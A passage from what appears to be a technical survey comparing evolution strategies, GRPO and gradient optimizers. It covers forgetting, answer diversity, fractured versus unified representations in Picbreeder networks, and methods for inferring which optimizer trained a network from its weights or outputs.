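| 128 | +48.6 points | −0.6 ± 1.9 points |
| 256 | +48.4 points | +0.3 ± 1.8 points |

A small training set alone therefore does not cause much forgetting. The results fit the random-walk account, in which the expected rise in the old loss is $\tfrac12\,\tfrac{\alpha^2T}{N}$ times the sum of the curvatures over all weights. Increasing the number of perturbed models, $N$, from 30 to 256 cuts this expected rise about 8.5-fold. With a population of 30, Schweighofer and colleagues got a similar benefit by pulling the weights back toward their original values at each step. Both changes limit drift without reducing what the model learns, so drift is a likely cause of the forgetting.

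The random-walk account is incomplete, however. A random walk keeps moving away from its start on average, but in one run by Schweighofer and colleagues, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points over the first 300 steps and then returned to its original level. They therefore describe performance as drifting rather than permanently lost. They also found that GRPO can cause forgetting, most clearly when training on logic puzzles lowered accuracy on GSM8K. Across their models and tasks, the median change was −2.5 points for ES with a population of 30 and +0.3 for GRPO.

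### Which weight changes matter

Ba and colleagues offer another reason why large changes may do little harm. They found that resetting small weight changes to zero, about 78% of all changes, moved accuracy on the training task by less than half a point. They conclude that the useful part of ES training is concentrated in a minority of large changes.

The remaining changes still account for roughly 70% of the squared distance from the original model. This is close to what random drift alone would produce, since if all the changes followed a single bell curve, the largest fifth or so would account for about two thirds of the squared distance. The 7-billion-parameter model is also weak evidence, because ES had slightly lowered its accuracy and undoing the changes returned it to its original level. In the Llama model, removing 93% of the changes erased most of the gain.

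The largest changes were mostly in normalization layers under ES and in the input or output vocabulary layers under GRPO. Rounding in bfloat16 may explain part of this, because larger weights can change only in larger steps and normalization weights are often larger than other weights.

### Wider coverage of correct answers

ES seems to preserve much of the answer diversity that GRPO loses. Ba and colleagues measured pass@K after training models with each method, using about the same compute. The first three rows show averages over GSM8K and five other tasks, and the last shows an average over four mathematics benchmarks.

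| Model | Pass@1: original, GRPO, ES | Pass@32: original, GRPO, ES |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0, 42.9, 41.5 | 80.2, 79.9, 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1, 47.1, 45.9 | 78.6, 77.0, 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1, 61.0, 59.6 | 83.0, 81.5, 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7, 52.9, 49.9 | 77.4, 78.0, 78.9 |

GRPO had the best single-attempt accuracy in every row, and ES had the best chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts. ES also learned less, so it might have kept its coverage simply by changing the model's behavior less.

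*Beyond the Best Guess* by Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) provides evidence against that explanation. Across models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, ES usually overtook reinforcement learning once the models had about two attempts at each problem. On a set of olympiad problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ES gained 56 problems that the original had failed and lost 15 that it had solved. A published model trained with reinforcement learning from the same starting point gained 33 and lost 49. ES therefore added more new solutions as well as preserving more old ones. For the larger models, the comparison relies on published models like this one, whose training may have differed in other ways.

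The reinforcement learning model also repeated its wrong answers more than the ES model did. On more than a quarter of the problems it failed, it gave nearly the same wrong answer every time. This matters when people sample several answers and take the most common one. Hayes and colleagues found that ES became more accurate than reinforcement learning under this procedure as the number of samples grew.

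Ba and colleagues attribute the coverage to diversity among the perturbed models. If one model solves a problem 10% of the time and another 50%, and each tries once, at least one succeeds with probability $1-0.9\times0.5=55\%$. If a single model with the average rate of 30% tries twice, it succeeds at least once with probability 51%. But ES returns only one model, and their proof that this model keeps the advantage assumes that it stays close enough to a weighted mixture of the perturbed models.

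Sampling during training is another possible cause. In the GSM8K experiments, the ES models always gave their most likely answer, while GRPO sampled answers at random. A model that always gives its most likely answer gains no reward from becoming more confident in it, so ES may have narrowed the distribution less than GRPO did. Training a model with ES and random sampling on the same task would show how much of the coverage comes from the sampling method.

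### Robustness to noise in language models

In both the walkers and the language models, ES and gradient-based reinforcement learning can reach similar rewards with different weights. Robustness to noise, which set the walkers apart, remains unconfirmed in language models. Hayes and colleagues suggest that ES preserves knowledge by moving models into flat regions, but their evidence comes from the models' answers and doesn't show how those answers change when the weights are perturbed.

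The effect may be weaker here than in the walkers. Each perturbed copy of Qwen3-4B lay about 95 from the center, farther than 100 steps of training moved the center. These copies still worked well enough for their rewards to guide learning, so the pretrained model was already robust to such noise. The close match with the random-walk formula also suggests that the reward was nearly flat in most directions, which leaves the averaged objective little sharpness to remove.

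To test this, researchers could add equal noise to ES and GRPO models with the same accuracy, as Lehman and colleagues did with the walkers. Lehman and colleagues also suggested in 2018 that robust networks might need fewer bits per weight, but they did not test it. Researchers could do so by rounding the models' weights to four bits.

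## Different internal structure behind identical outputs

A model trained with ES and one trained with GRPO can be equally accurate on a benchmark and still answer other questions differently. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) avoids this uncertainty by comparing networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its color, so the picture shows the network's output for every input.

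Researchers studied two networks that draw nearly identical skulls but build them up in very different ways. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors created pictures by selective breeding. The other learned by gradient descent to copy the first one's output.

### Breeding pictures without a target

Each network takes a pixel's horizontal position $x$, its vertical position $y$ and its distance from the center, and returns a hue, a saturation and a brightness. The neurons use several activation functions, including sine waves and bell curves. A bell curve has the same height at $x$ and $-x$, so a single neuron that applies it to $x$ produces a symmetric pattern that later neurons can use.

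Picbreeder worked in a loop:

1. A visitor started from small random networks or from a picture that someone else had published.
2. The site displayed 15 pictures, and the visitor chose one or more as parents.
3. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT changed the parents' weights at random, occasionally added neurons or connections, and combined the networks if there were several parents.
4. The visitor chose again from the new pictures, and could publish a result for others to develop further.

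Open-ended search is a learning algorithm that has no fixed target and keeps interesting results as new starting points. Someone who began with a picture of an egg could switch to a teapot if one appeared. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces one picture of a car back through a frog and an eye to a face. Evolution strategies, by contrast, adjust a fixed set of weights toward a fixed reward.

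To make the copy, Kumar and colleagues first rewrote the evolved skull network as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They kept this architecture, drew new random weights and trained them for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull. They call the method SGD, but each step used all 65,536 pixels, so there was no batch noise.

### Neuron pictures and weight sweeps

A neuron's activation at every pixel also forms a picture, which shows what the neuron contributes. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists to the output. Some neurons outline the whole skull, and others correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. The network has only 24 distinct neuron pictures, because many neurons just pass a value to a later layer. The copy has far more distinct pictures, many of them fine and irregular, and their left and right halves do not match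 until the output layer.

Kumar and colleagues then ran weight sweeps, varying one weight at a time and watching how the picture changed. In the evolved network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made an eye wink, while the picture remained a skull. In the copy, changing any weight produced a meaningless distortion and nearly always broke the symmetry. The team chose the sweeps in the paper to show both networks at their best, and also published the full set.

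A butterfly and an apple gave similar results. Changing one weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem from side to side. In the copy, a weight that changes the size of the apple also changes the stem.

### Fractured, entangled, unified and factored

In what Kumar and colleagues call a fractured entangled representation, a network handles one idea with several disconnected mechanisms (fractured), and mechanisms that should be independent affect one another (entangled). In a unified factored representation, each idea has one mechanism, and independent ideas stay separate.

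A function of one variable is enough to show fracture. Both of these formulas give $|x|$ when all their weights are 1:

$$w\,|x|\qquad\text{and}\qquad a\max(x,0)+b\max(-x,0).$$

Raising $w$ to 1.5 changes the outputs at $x=1$ and $x=-1$ from 1 to 1.5, so the function stays symmetric. Raising $a$ to 1.5 changes only the output at $x=1$. The second formula is fractured because it stores the slope twice.

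As an example of entanglement, suppose a network computes an apple's width as $h_1+h_2$ and its stem length as $h_1-h_2$. With $h_1=2$ and $h_2=1$, the width is 3 and the stem length is 1. Increasing $h_1$ by 1 makes the width 4 and the stem length 2, so changing $h_1$ alone can't widen the apple without lengthening the stem.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, a theoretical paper from 2025, describes fractured representations in causal terms, as ones that can match a better representation on observed data but differ from it under intervention.

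### Other coordinates and activation functions

The entangled apple shows why pictures of individual neurons can mislead. If we use $h_1+h_2$ and $h_1-h_2$ as coordinates, the width and the stem separate perfectly. Neurons are only one possible set of coordinates for a layer, so the skull copy might also be orderly in another set.

Kumar and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they rotated each layer's activations to align with the directions of greatest variation, which made the copy look only slightly more orderly. Second, they changed a whole column of weights in a random direction, which is equivalent to changing one weight after a random rotation. This still broke up the copy's image, while the evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways.

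The argument is simpler for symmetry, because any weighted sum of symmetric pictures is symmetric. If all of a layer's features were symmetric in some coordinate system, all its neurons would be symmetric too. The lopsided neurons therefore show that the copy carries asymmetric information. The case is weaker for separate features such as the eyes and mouth, because a random direction usually mixes them, and testing a few rotations can't rule out all the others.

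The unusual activation functions don't explain the result either. When the team trained standard networks with only ReLU activations, the neuron pictures were again irregular. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) repeated the butterfly experiment with Adam in *Are UFOs Real?* and found the same irregularity. The replication is not fully independent, since two of its four authors, Lehman and Stanley, also worked on the original.

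### What else differed between the two skulls

Researchers can attribute a difference to the optimizer only if nothing else changes. The evolved skull had no fixed target, people selected its ancestors, and its architecture grew over time. The copy had a fixed target, a fixed architecture and no human intervention during training.

Using the skull as the test image also favors the evolved network. Picbreeder's visitors found a network whose picture happened to look like a skull, so a compact symmetric solution for that picture was guaranteed to exist. They did not have to match a given picture, whereas gradient descent had to match that exact one from random weights.

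Kumar and colleagues warn against blaming SGD itself. They use the term "conventional SGD" to mean training a fixed architecture toward a single target, and they expect other methods, including evolutionary ones, to produce fractured networks under the same conditions. They also suspect that the order of discovery matters. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry between iterations 20 and 36, before anything resembled a face, and later networks inherited it. The copy learned both halves at once, and using one mechanism for both does not lower the squared error.

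Some evidence is available on each of these differences.

In 2011, Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks to reproduce fixed target pictures from Picbreeder, without human selection. According to Kumar and colleagues, the resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the Picbreeder networks that first produced the pictures. A fixed target can therefore lead to needlessly large networks even without gradient descent, although size is only an indirect sign of fractured internal structure.

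Earle and colleagues reran Picbreeder with vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, in place of human visitors. They then varied individual weights in one of the resulting networks, which drew a skull. The picture changed more smoothly than in the SGD copy and usually still looked like a skull, but no weight cleanly controlled a wink or the mouth. Some of the regularity may therefore not depend on human selection. The team notes that its skull was cruder than the original, and that the comparison with the SGD copy doesn't separate the effect of NEAT from that of a difference in architecture.

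Kumar and colleagues also tried to train the evolved network's original sparse wiring from new random weights, but all three runs got stuck before reproducing the skull. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, had more success when they trained the evolved wiring from new weights with Adam. With suitable settings, they obtained partly symmetric neurons. Some of the order in the evolved network may therefore come from its wiring.

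Do and colleagues also produced more regular networks without evolved wiring. They trained a dense network, removed neurons whose pictures closely resembled those of others in the same layer, retrained it and repeated the process. This reduced a skull network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its neurons more symmetric. Three other pruning methods did not have this effect at similar sizes. However, the result was fragile, appearing with 12 layers but not with 11 or 13.

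Sheppard and colleagues kept gradient descent but added a term to the loss. A second network, an autoencoder, compresses each neuron's picture to two numbers and then reconstructs it, and the main network is trained to draw the butterfly while keeping the reconstruction error low. In successful runs, more of the main network's neurons were symmetric, but the outcome depended on the starting weights, and the butterfly's small body came out slightly worse. The result shows that gradient descent can reach more regular solutions than it does by default. Because the added term rewards simple neuron pictures, their neatness alone doesn't show that the network is better in other ways.

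Do and colleagues report that networks trained with the Muon optimizer were more stable after pruning than those trained with Adam, but Muon also reached a lower training loss. On a simpler task of combining stripes, SGD, Adam and Muon all did best at the same width and depth, but Muon found orderly solutions most often and Adam least often. In the routing task described earlier, however, spectral descent failed to find the shared rule, so Muon does not consistently favor unified or fractured solutions across these tasks.

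None of these experiments isolates the effect of using gradient steps instead of random mutation. A direct test would let people choose among networks modified by gradient descent, with an architecture that could grow and no fixed target.

### Turning weight sweeps into a score

Most of this evidence depends on someone judging by eye that pictures are orderly. Do and colleagues proposed a numerical score. They add 0.5 to one non-zero weight at a time and use a vision-language model to check whether the picture still shows the same object. The score is the fraction of these weights for which it does.

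Under this score, a weight with no effect on the picture passes, even though it contributes nothing to a good representation. The result also depends on the scale of the weights, as in the noise test on the simulated walkers. In a layer with 25 inputs, the usual starting weights are around 0.2, so adding 0.5 is a large disturbance. The main text takes "Yes" to mean that the object is unchanged, but the published prompt asks whether the content has changed, which reverses the meaning of "Yes". The scores are hard to interpret without knowing which version the team used.

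### From skulls to language models

Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models may have the same problem. Their argument depends on four claims:

1. Networks with the same outputs can have very different internal structure.
2. Gradient descent toward a fixed objective tends to produce fractured and entangled structure.
3. Large language models have such structure too.
4. It makes them worse at generalizing, learning new things and being creative.

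The skulls are strong evidence that networks with identical outputs can have different internal structure. The evidence that gradient descent tends to produce fractured networks is more limited, because it comes mainly from tiny networks that draw a few pictures.

However, ordinary training can produce orderly structure, at least on a task with a simple exact rule. Sheppard and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 with AdamW and weight decay. It fitted the training examples within 1,000 steps but did not solve the held-out ones until about step 79,000, a delay known as grokking. Over that period, regular patterns gradually formed in its neurons and attention weights, though the training loss had no added term to encourage them.

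Kumar and colleagues suggest that more varied data might have a similar unifying effect, for example if one network learned to draw many skulls. Do and colleagues trained one network on the skull, butterfly and apple together and found no orderly structure, even after pruning. But three unlike pictures are a weak test of that idea, because the network had few examples of any shared pattern.

For language models, the best-known example is a counting problem. When GPT-3 was asked how many things someone has with 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. Kumar and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 used different mechanisms to add different kinds of objects. But a model that adds all objects the same way would make the same mistake if it misread one of the numbers in the second question. Repeating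 the same two questions three times can't show which explanation is right.

GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Kumar and colleagues note that it might have learned one general procedure, or enough separate ones to cover the common cases. Its behavior alone can't show which, just as the skull image doesn't show how a network draws it.

Studies of models' internals provide stronger evidence. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), cited by Kumar and colleagues, found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of partial rules, each of which applies only to some numbers. Other researchers found a similar collection of local rules in a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Both results fit the idea of fracture, but they concern narrow skills.

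Some evidence, however, suggests that trained networks can have orderly internal structure. Sheppard and colleagues cite studies that found orderly geometric structures in language models for counting, days of the week and colors. They also cite Cammarata's 2026 article *Neural networks are already clean*, which suggests that networks are easier to understand than researchers had thought. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes that transformers represent independent parts of their data in separate, perpendicular sets of directions. For five independent parts with three states each, this takes 10 dimensions, while representing every combination separately takes 243. These directions need not line up with single neurons, so a model could look entangled when examined neuron by neuron and still be well factored.

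Sheppard and colleagues suggest that a single model may have orderly representations for topics with plenty of training data and fractured ones for rarer topics. Fracture would then be hardest to find with common benchmarks, because those test well-covered topics.

The claim that fracture is harmful has the least direct support. Kumar and colleagues swept the weights by hand, which shows what lies near each network in weight space, but they did not train either skull network on anything new. They could test the claim by training both networks to draw a winking skull and comparing how quickly each learns and how much of the original it preserves. Lehman and Stanley have announced a report, *Unified factored representations resist catastrophic forgetting*, which was still forthcoming in November 2026.

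The grokking experiments of Sheppard and colleagues are the closest existing test in a transformer. With weight decay alone, the median run needed 98,000 steps to solve the held-out problems. Adding an autoencoder that compressed each layer's attention pattern cut this to 13,000. An autoencoder with fixed random weights cut it to 33,000, so part of the gain came from limiting the attention patterns to a few dimensions, which did not require a learned model of good structure. Without weight decay, all eight runs with no autoencoder eventually solved the held-out problems, but only one of eight did when an autoencoder compressed individual neurons' activations. Pressure toward regularity can therefore speed up or prevent generalization, depending on the kind of pressure.

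## How hidden properties are detected and traced to the algorithm

Kumar and colleagues knew how each of the two skull networks had come about before they compared them. Inferring the learning algorithm from a network is a separate task. Researchers can do this without finding out why the network behaves as it does, because a property can identify the algorithm without affecting behavior. Showing that a property explains behavior takes a different kind of experiment.

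### Identifying the learning rule from simple statistics

Neuroscientists don't know what rule the brain uses to change its connections. To study how such a rule could be identified, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, used artificial networks, where the rule is known. They trained 1,056 networks, each with one of four rules. Two of the rules, SGD with momentum and Adam, use the exact gradient. Computing it requires sending the error backward through the same weights that carried the signal forward, which real neurons probably can't do. The other two rules avoid this. Feedback alignment sends the error back through random weights, and information alignment sends it through separate weights that also change during training.

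The networks covered ten architectures and four tasks: two image classification tasks, recognizing words in noisy speech, and learning from unlabeled images. For each layer, the team computed statistics such as the mean, variance and median of the weights, the activations, and the sensitivity of the layer's outputs to its inputs. They kept 24 statistics at 21 points in training, or 504 numbers per layer, and trained classifiers to identify the learning rule from these numbers.

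Random guessing would identify the right rule 25% of the time. The paper plots its accuracies without giving numbers, but it reports that the best classifier, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), hardly ever mistook one rule for another, and most of its mistakes were between Adam and SGD. It did about equally well with weights, activations or sensitivities alone. Differences in the networks' performance can't explain the result, because SGD and information alignment were easy to separate even among networks with similar accuracy on ImageNet, a large image dataset.

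The classifier also transferred to unseen architectures, with accuracy not much lower when the team trained it on nine architectures and tested it on the tenth. This test is more convincing than the main one, which treated each layer as a separate example, so a random split could put layers of the same network in both the training and test sets. Transfer to unseen tasks varied more and was weakest for learning from unlabeled images and for the small networks trained on CIFAR-10.

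The study gives limited evidence about finished networks because its classifiers saw statistics from the whole course of training, and their accuracy fell when the team trained them on one third of that course and tested them on another. The learning rules also came with different settings. In most networks, the learning rate was 0.001 for Adam and feedback alignment and at least ten times higher for the other two rules. On CIFAR-10, the penalty on large weights was ten million times weaker for information alignment than for the other rules. A classifier could partly succeed by recognizing these settings, which would still identify the learning algorithm as a whole, but not the update rule by itself.

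### Predicting how activity should change

A classifier of this kind needs many labeled examples of each learning rule, which no one has for the brain. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (Portes, Schmid and Murray, 2022) instead derives how each rule should change a network's activity and compares these predictions with the observed change.

They simulated an experiment in which an animal moves a cursor with its brain activity. A recurrent network, whose activity at one moment feeds into the next, has activity $h$, and a matrix $W$ chosen by the experimenter turns this into a cursor position $Wh$. After the network has learned the task, the experimenter changes $W$, and the network has to learn again. If $\epsilon$ is the cursor's error, the two rules predict average weight changes in the directions

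$$\Delta_{\text{supervised}}\propto\sum M\epsilon\,h^\top,\qquad \Delta_{\text{reinforcement}}\propto\sum W^\top\epsilon\,h^\top.$$

The supervised learner uses $M$, an imperfect estimate of $W^\top$, to determine how much each neuron contributed to the error. The reinforcement learner adds random noise to its neurons and strengthens whatever raised the reward. Its updates follow the true gradient on average, so the average update contains the true $W^\top$.

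For example, suppose two neurons contribute equally to the cursor's position, so $W^\top$ points along $(1,1)$, but the supervised learner's estimate is $(1,0)$. If the neurons' responses change by $(0.9,0.2)$ during learning, the cosine similarity is 0.98 with the supervised prediction, $(1,0)$, and 0.84 with $(1,1)$, so supervised learning is the better explanation.

In the simulations, the method usually identified the right learning rule when $M$ and $W^\top$ were different enough. It failed when the supervised learner improved its estimate until $M$ nearly matched $W^\top$. It also failed for reinforcement learning when strong feedback from the cursor dominated the activity, and for supervised learning when the noise varied in very few directions. The method therefore detects an error in credit assignment, which a supervised learner need not make. Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO both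 send errors back through the correct weights, so the method could not tell them apart without a new prediction of how they differ.

### Reading the optimizer from outputs or final weights

Even someone who can only query a network may be able to infer its optimizer. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh et al. (2017) trained 10,000 classifiers of handwritten digits with SGD, Adam or RMSprop (a relative of Adam), while also varying the architecture, batch size and training data. They discarded those below 98% accuracy and trained a second network to infer these settings from the remaining classifiers' answers to 100 images.

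| What the second network saw | Accuracy in naming the optimizer |
|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 33.3% |
| The most likely digit for each image | 36.1% |
| The least likely digit for each image | 53.6% |
| All ten digits in order of likelihood | 65.3% |
| The probabilities of all ten digits | 71.8% |
| The same, for 100 specially designed images | 79.3% |

Good classifiers agree on nearly every digit, so their top answers give almost no information about how the networks were trained. The small probabilities they give to wrong digits differ much more. But Oh and colleagues trained every network with a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times the rate Nayebi and colleagues used for Adam, so the second network may have detected Adam with an unsuitable learning rate rather than Adam as people normally use it.

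In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 small image classifiers with randomly chosen settings, including the same three types of optimizer and learning rates from 0.0002 to 0.005. A second network, given all the weights of a trained classifier, could infer the optimizer, dataset, activation function and distribution of starting weights with fairly high accuracy, but not the batch size. For the optimizer, a linear classifier given only summary statistics of each layer did nearly as well. Most of its information came from the biases of the convolutional layers, which are constants that a layer adds to its outputs.

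Such a classifier could help someone who wants to recover training data with the method of Habani and colleagues, which requires knowing the optimizer.

### What researchers can read from language models

There seems to be no published classifier that identifies which optimizer trained a language model, though researchers have made measurements that one could use. Qu and colleagues found that the query, key and value matrices had a higher stable rank with Muon than with Adam throughout pretraining, and more evenly spread singular values. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) reports different distributions of singular values for Muon and AdamW in a model with half a billion parameters. Finding differences between known models is still far from identifying the optimizer of an unknown one, because architecture, data and length of training could also change these measurements.

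Training a weight-reading method requires many models that differ in known ways. *A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026) notes that researchers developed most of these methods on small image classifiers and similar networks. It builds a collection of language models that differ only in their mix of pretraining data. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) criticizes an existing collection of image classifiers for varying only the random seed.

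Identifying a model's ancestor is easier. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, summarized each weight matrix by the shape of its spectrum and compared up to 499 models. If $\lambda_1\le\dots\le\lambda_n$ are the squared singular values of a matrix, the summary is

$$\alpha=1+\frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\left(\lambda_{n-i+1}/\lambda_{n-k}\right)},\qquad k=\frac n2.$$

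For squared singular values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, this gives $1+2/(\ln4+\ln2)\approx1.96$. Multiplying the matrix by ten leaves $\alpha$ unchanged because the formula uses only ratios. Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3, a model post-trained from it, both had an $\alpha$ of about 2.85, while the older Llama 2 had a clearly different value. The signature therefore reflects all of pretraining, including the architecture, data and optimizer. Later training barely changes it, so it is unlikely to reveal whether that training used supervised examples or reinforcement learning.

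Outputs may be more useful for that question. After supervised fine-tuning, a model often gives unusually high probability to the examples it trained on. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) finds that after reinforcement learning, a model's repeated attempts at prompts it trained on instead become more alike. The paper uses this effect to detect training prompts, but the difference between these two effects might also help identify the training method. Large models may be harder, however. *WildTrace* (2026) tested methods for detecting training data on realistically post-trained language models and found that most performed close to chance. Detection worsened as the training set grew from 20,000 to 2 million examples.

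A correct identification can also come from background knowledge. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a language model asked to interpret a network's weights may name the right dataset by guessing a common public one. Someone who always answered "AdamW" when asked which optimizer trained a public language model would also often be right without examining the weights.

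### Testing whether a property explains behavior

A convincing test of the causal claim has five steps:

1. Train networks with each algorithm on the same data, with the same architecture and starting weights.
2. Tune each algorithm separately.
3. Compare networks that perform equally well on the training task.
4. Measure the property in several runs of each algorithm.
5. Change the property directly, and see whether the behavior changes with it.

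To trace a hidden property to the learning algorithm, researchers first need to rule out the most obvious alternative causes, including differences in starting weights as well as data. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that language models from different random seeds remain distinguishable even after training on identical data in the same order. A difference between one Adam network and one SGD network could therefore come from their seeds. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) avoids this problem by starting all its runs from the same weights. Repeating the comparison from several starting points then shows whether the difference between optimizers exceeds the ordinary variation between runs.

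Tuning each algorithm separately helps researchers avoid mistaking poor training for a property of the algorithm. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), AdamW's validation loss on a collection of books was 3.50 with a learning rate of 0.0001, 3.31 with 0.004 and 3.85 with 0.01, so a single shared learning rate could suit one optimizer and handicap another. Liu and colleagues' conclusion about LoRA also depended on comparing a range of learning rates.

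Tuning each optimizer separately can make the networks differ in more than the optimizer. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, the best weight decay for a larger model was 0.1 for AdamW and 0.01 for Muon. Weight decay affects the size of the weights, which in turn affects many measurements of sharpness and robustness. Repeating the comparison with the same settings for both optimizers can show which differences come from the optimizer and which from the weight decay.

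Matching performance rules out the possibility that one network has simply learned more, as Watts and colleagues did when they compared SAM and AdamW models with equal pretraining loss. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, show why this matters with a family of optimizers whose step for weight $i$ is

$$-\eta\,\frac{m_i}{(v_i+\varepsilon)^p}.$$

Here $m_i$ and $v_i$ are Adam's two running averages, and $\varepsilon$ is its stability constant. Setting $p=0$ gives SGD with momentum, and $p=\tfrac12$ gives Adam. If two weights have $v=1$ and $v=0.01$, Adam scales the second weight's averaged gradient by a factor ten times as large as the first's. With $p=\tfrac14$ the ratio is about 3.2, and with $p=0$ it is 1. Changing the learning rate $\eta$ scales both steps equally.

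When the team compared networks at equal training loss in controlled experiments, most differences between learning rates disappeared, but values of $p$ still differed in how they distributed the updates over the network. Much of the apparent effect of the learning rate after a fixed number of epochs may therefore come from some networks being further along in training. Equal average loss can also hide differences between examples. On a set of photographs in 100 classes, a larger $p$ lowered the loss on most images but could raise it on the hardest ones.

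However, matching networks by loss can create a new difference. If one algorithm learns more slowly, its network needs more steps to reach the same loss, and the extra steps may change the property. Comparing the networks at several levels of loss, and also after equal numbers of steps, makes this effect easier to notice.

The fourth step is to establish that the algorithm produces the property. Researchers should measure the property before the success or failure it is supposed to explain. Otherwise they can search through many properties until one happens to fit.

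Only the fifth step tests whether a property causes the failure or is merely correlated with it. Suppose networks trained with algorithm A lose 10 points on an old task after fine-tuning, and those trained with B lose 4. If the A networks are given B's level of flatness, with nothing else changed, and then lose only 5 points, flatness can account for five points of the six-point difference. If they still lose 10, flatness can be used to tell which algorithm trained a network, but it doesn't explain the forgetting. If flatness is a cause, making the B networks sharper should also increase their forgetting, while an equally large change that doesn't affect flatness should leave forgetting the same in both groups.

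It is hard to change one property of a network and nothing else. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) comes close by swapping either the magnitude or the direction of the weights between two training runs and then continuing to train. Because AdamW stores running averages from earlier steps, those averages could have caused the later differences. The paper therefore repeats the experiment with fresh averages, with those of the run that received the swapped part, and with those of the run that supplied it. The main effects appeared in all three versions, so they came from the weights and not from the stored averages.

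Another control is to match step size between algorithms. In a task of recovering a matrix from partial measurements, *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) ran gradient descent with steps of the same norm as Muon's. This did not reproduce Muon's behavior, so step size can't be the whole explanation.

### What each measurement needs and misses

The measurements differ in how much access they require. An outsider can run a test with conflicting cues on a model that returns only answers, while measuring curvature requires the weights and suitable data.

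| Measurement | Access needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Weight spectrum, such as stable rank | Weights only | Which of the matrix's directions real inputs use |
| Curvature of the loss | Weights, data and the loss function | The effect of large changes, and of changes in directions not measured |
| Random noise added to the weights | Permission to alter the weights, and a test set | Damage in the few directions that later training may take |
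| Activation sparsity | Internal activations on sample inputs | Order that appears only in combinations of neurons |
| Output drift, such as KL divergence from the base model | Output probabilities of both models on the same prompts | Internal changes, and changes on other prompts |
| Tests with conflicting cues, such as a digit with the wrong pixel | Answers only, on specially made inputs | Cues nobody thought to test, and features the network contains but doesn't use |

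Combining measurements can fill some of these gaps. In the pixel experiment, for example, a classifier on the last hidden layer detected cues that the networks' answers did not reveal.

### Traces that have no effect on behavior

The biases in the study by Eilertsen and colleagues may carry a trace of the learning algorithm without affecting what the networks compute. All the networks used batch normalization, which subtracts from each channel its average over a batch of examples. When this step directly follows a convolution, as it usually does, it removes any constant the convolution's bias added. The bias then has no effect on the output, and its gradient is zero apart from rounding errors.

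SGD would leave such a bias almost unchanged, but Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, so it could turn even rounding errors into noticeable changes. A classifier could then recognize Adam from biases that don't affect the network's predictions. Eilertsen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would be easy to check by setting the biases to zero, correcting the stored averages to match, and measuring whether any output changes.

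The random drift left by evolution strategies (ES) is a similar case. The length of the weight change easily distinguishes ES from GRPO, yet most of that change had little effect on the training tasks. A classifier's accuracy therefore doesn't measure how much a property matters, since a tiny difference that appears in every run improves accuracy more than a large one that appears in half.

A trace that doesn't change a network's current outputs can still affect the network later. *Fiber Fingerprints of Hidden Learning-State Dynamics* (2026) cites earlier findings that rescaling a ReLU network without changing its function can substantially alter how it learns afterward. It also cites recurrent networks that store information about their training history in a form that doesn't affect the loss until learning resumes. Tests for an effect should therefore include the later change in question,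 such as further training or compression.

### One property standing in for another

An optimizer changes many properties at once. In Liu and colleagues' GPT-2 models, Muon produced a higher stable rank, denser activations and a lower pretraining loss than AdamW. If the Muon models then forget more, comparing the two groups cannot show which difference is responsible, because every property that differs between them correlates with the outcome. Varying one property among networks trained with the same optimizer gives more information, because the optimizer's other effects then stay roughly constant.

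The optimizer can also shift a measurement for reasons unrelated to the property it is meant to track. *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio* (2026) proposes a ratio for tracking generalization during training. In every internal weight matrix, the ratio's average peak was about 0.05 higher with Adam than with Muon. The paper attributes the gap to Muon's more uniform singular values. Someone who used the ratio to compare the two optimizers could mistake a difference in singular values for a difference in generalization.

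A property that an algorithm reliably leaves in networks may accompany better performance on one task and worse performance on another. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* reports that Muon preserved the stable rank of the weights in both a small language model and a small vision transformer. Muon had a lower validation loss than AdamW on the language task, but AdamW did better on the vision task. With AdamW, the stable rank collapsed only on the language task, so preserving it may help where it would otherwise collapse. But some other effect of Muon could explain both results equally well. To test this, researchers could train the language model with AdamW, prevent the collapse by other means, and see whether the validation loss improves.

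## Whether architecture, data and tuning explain the differences instead

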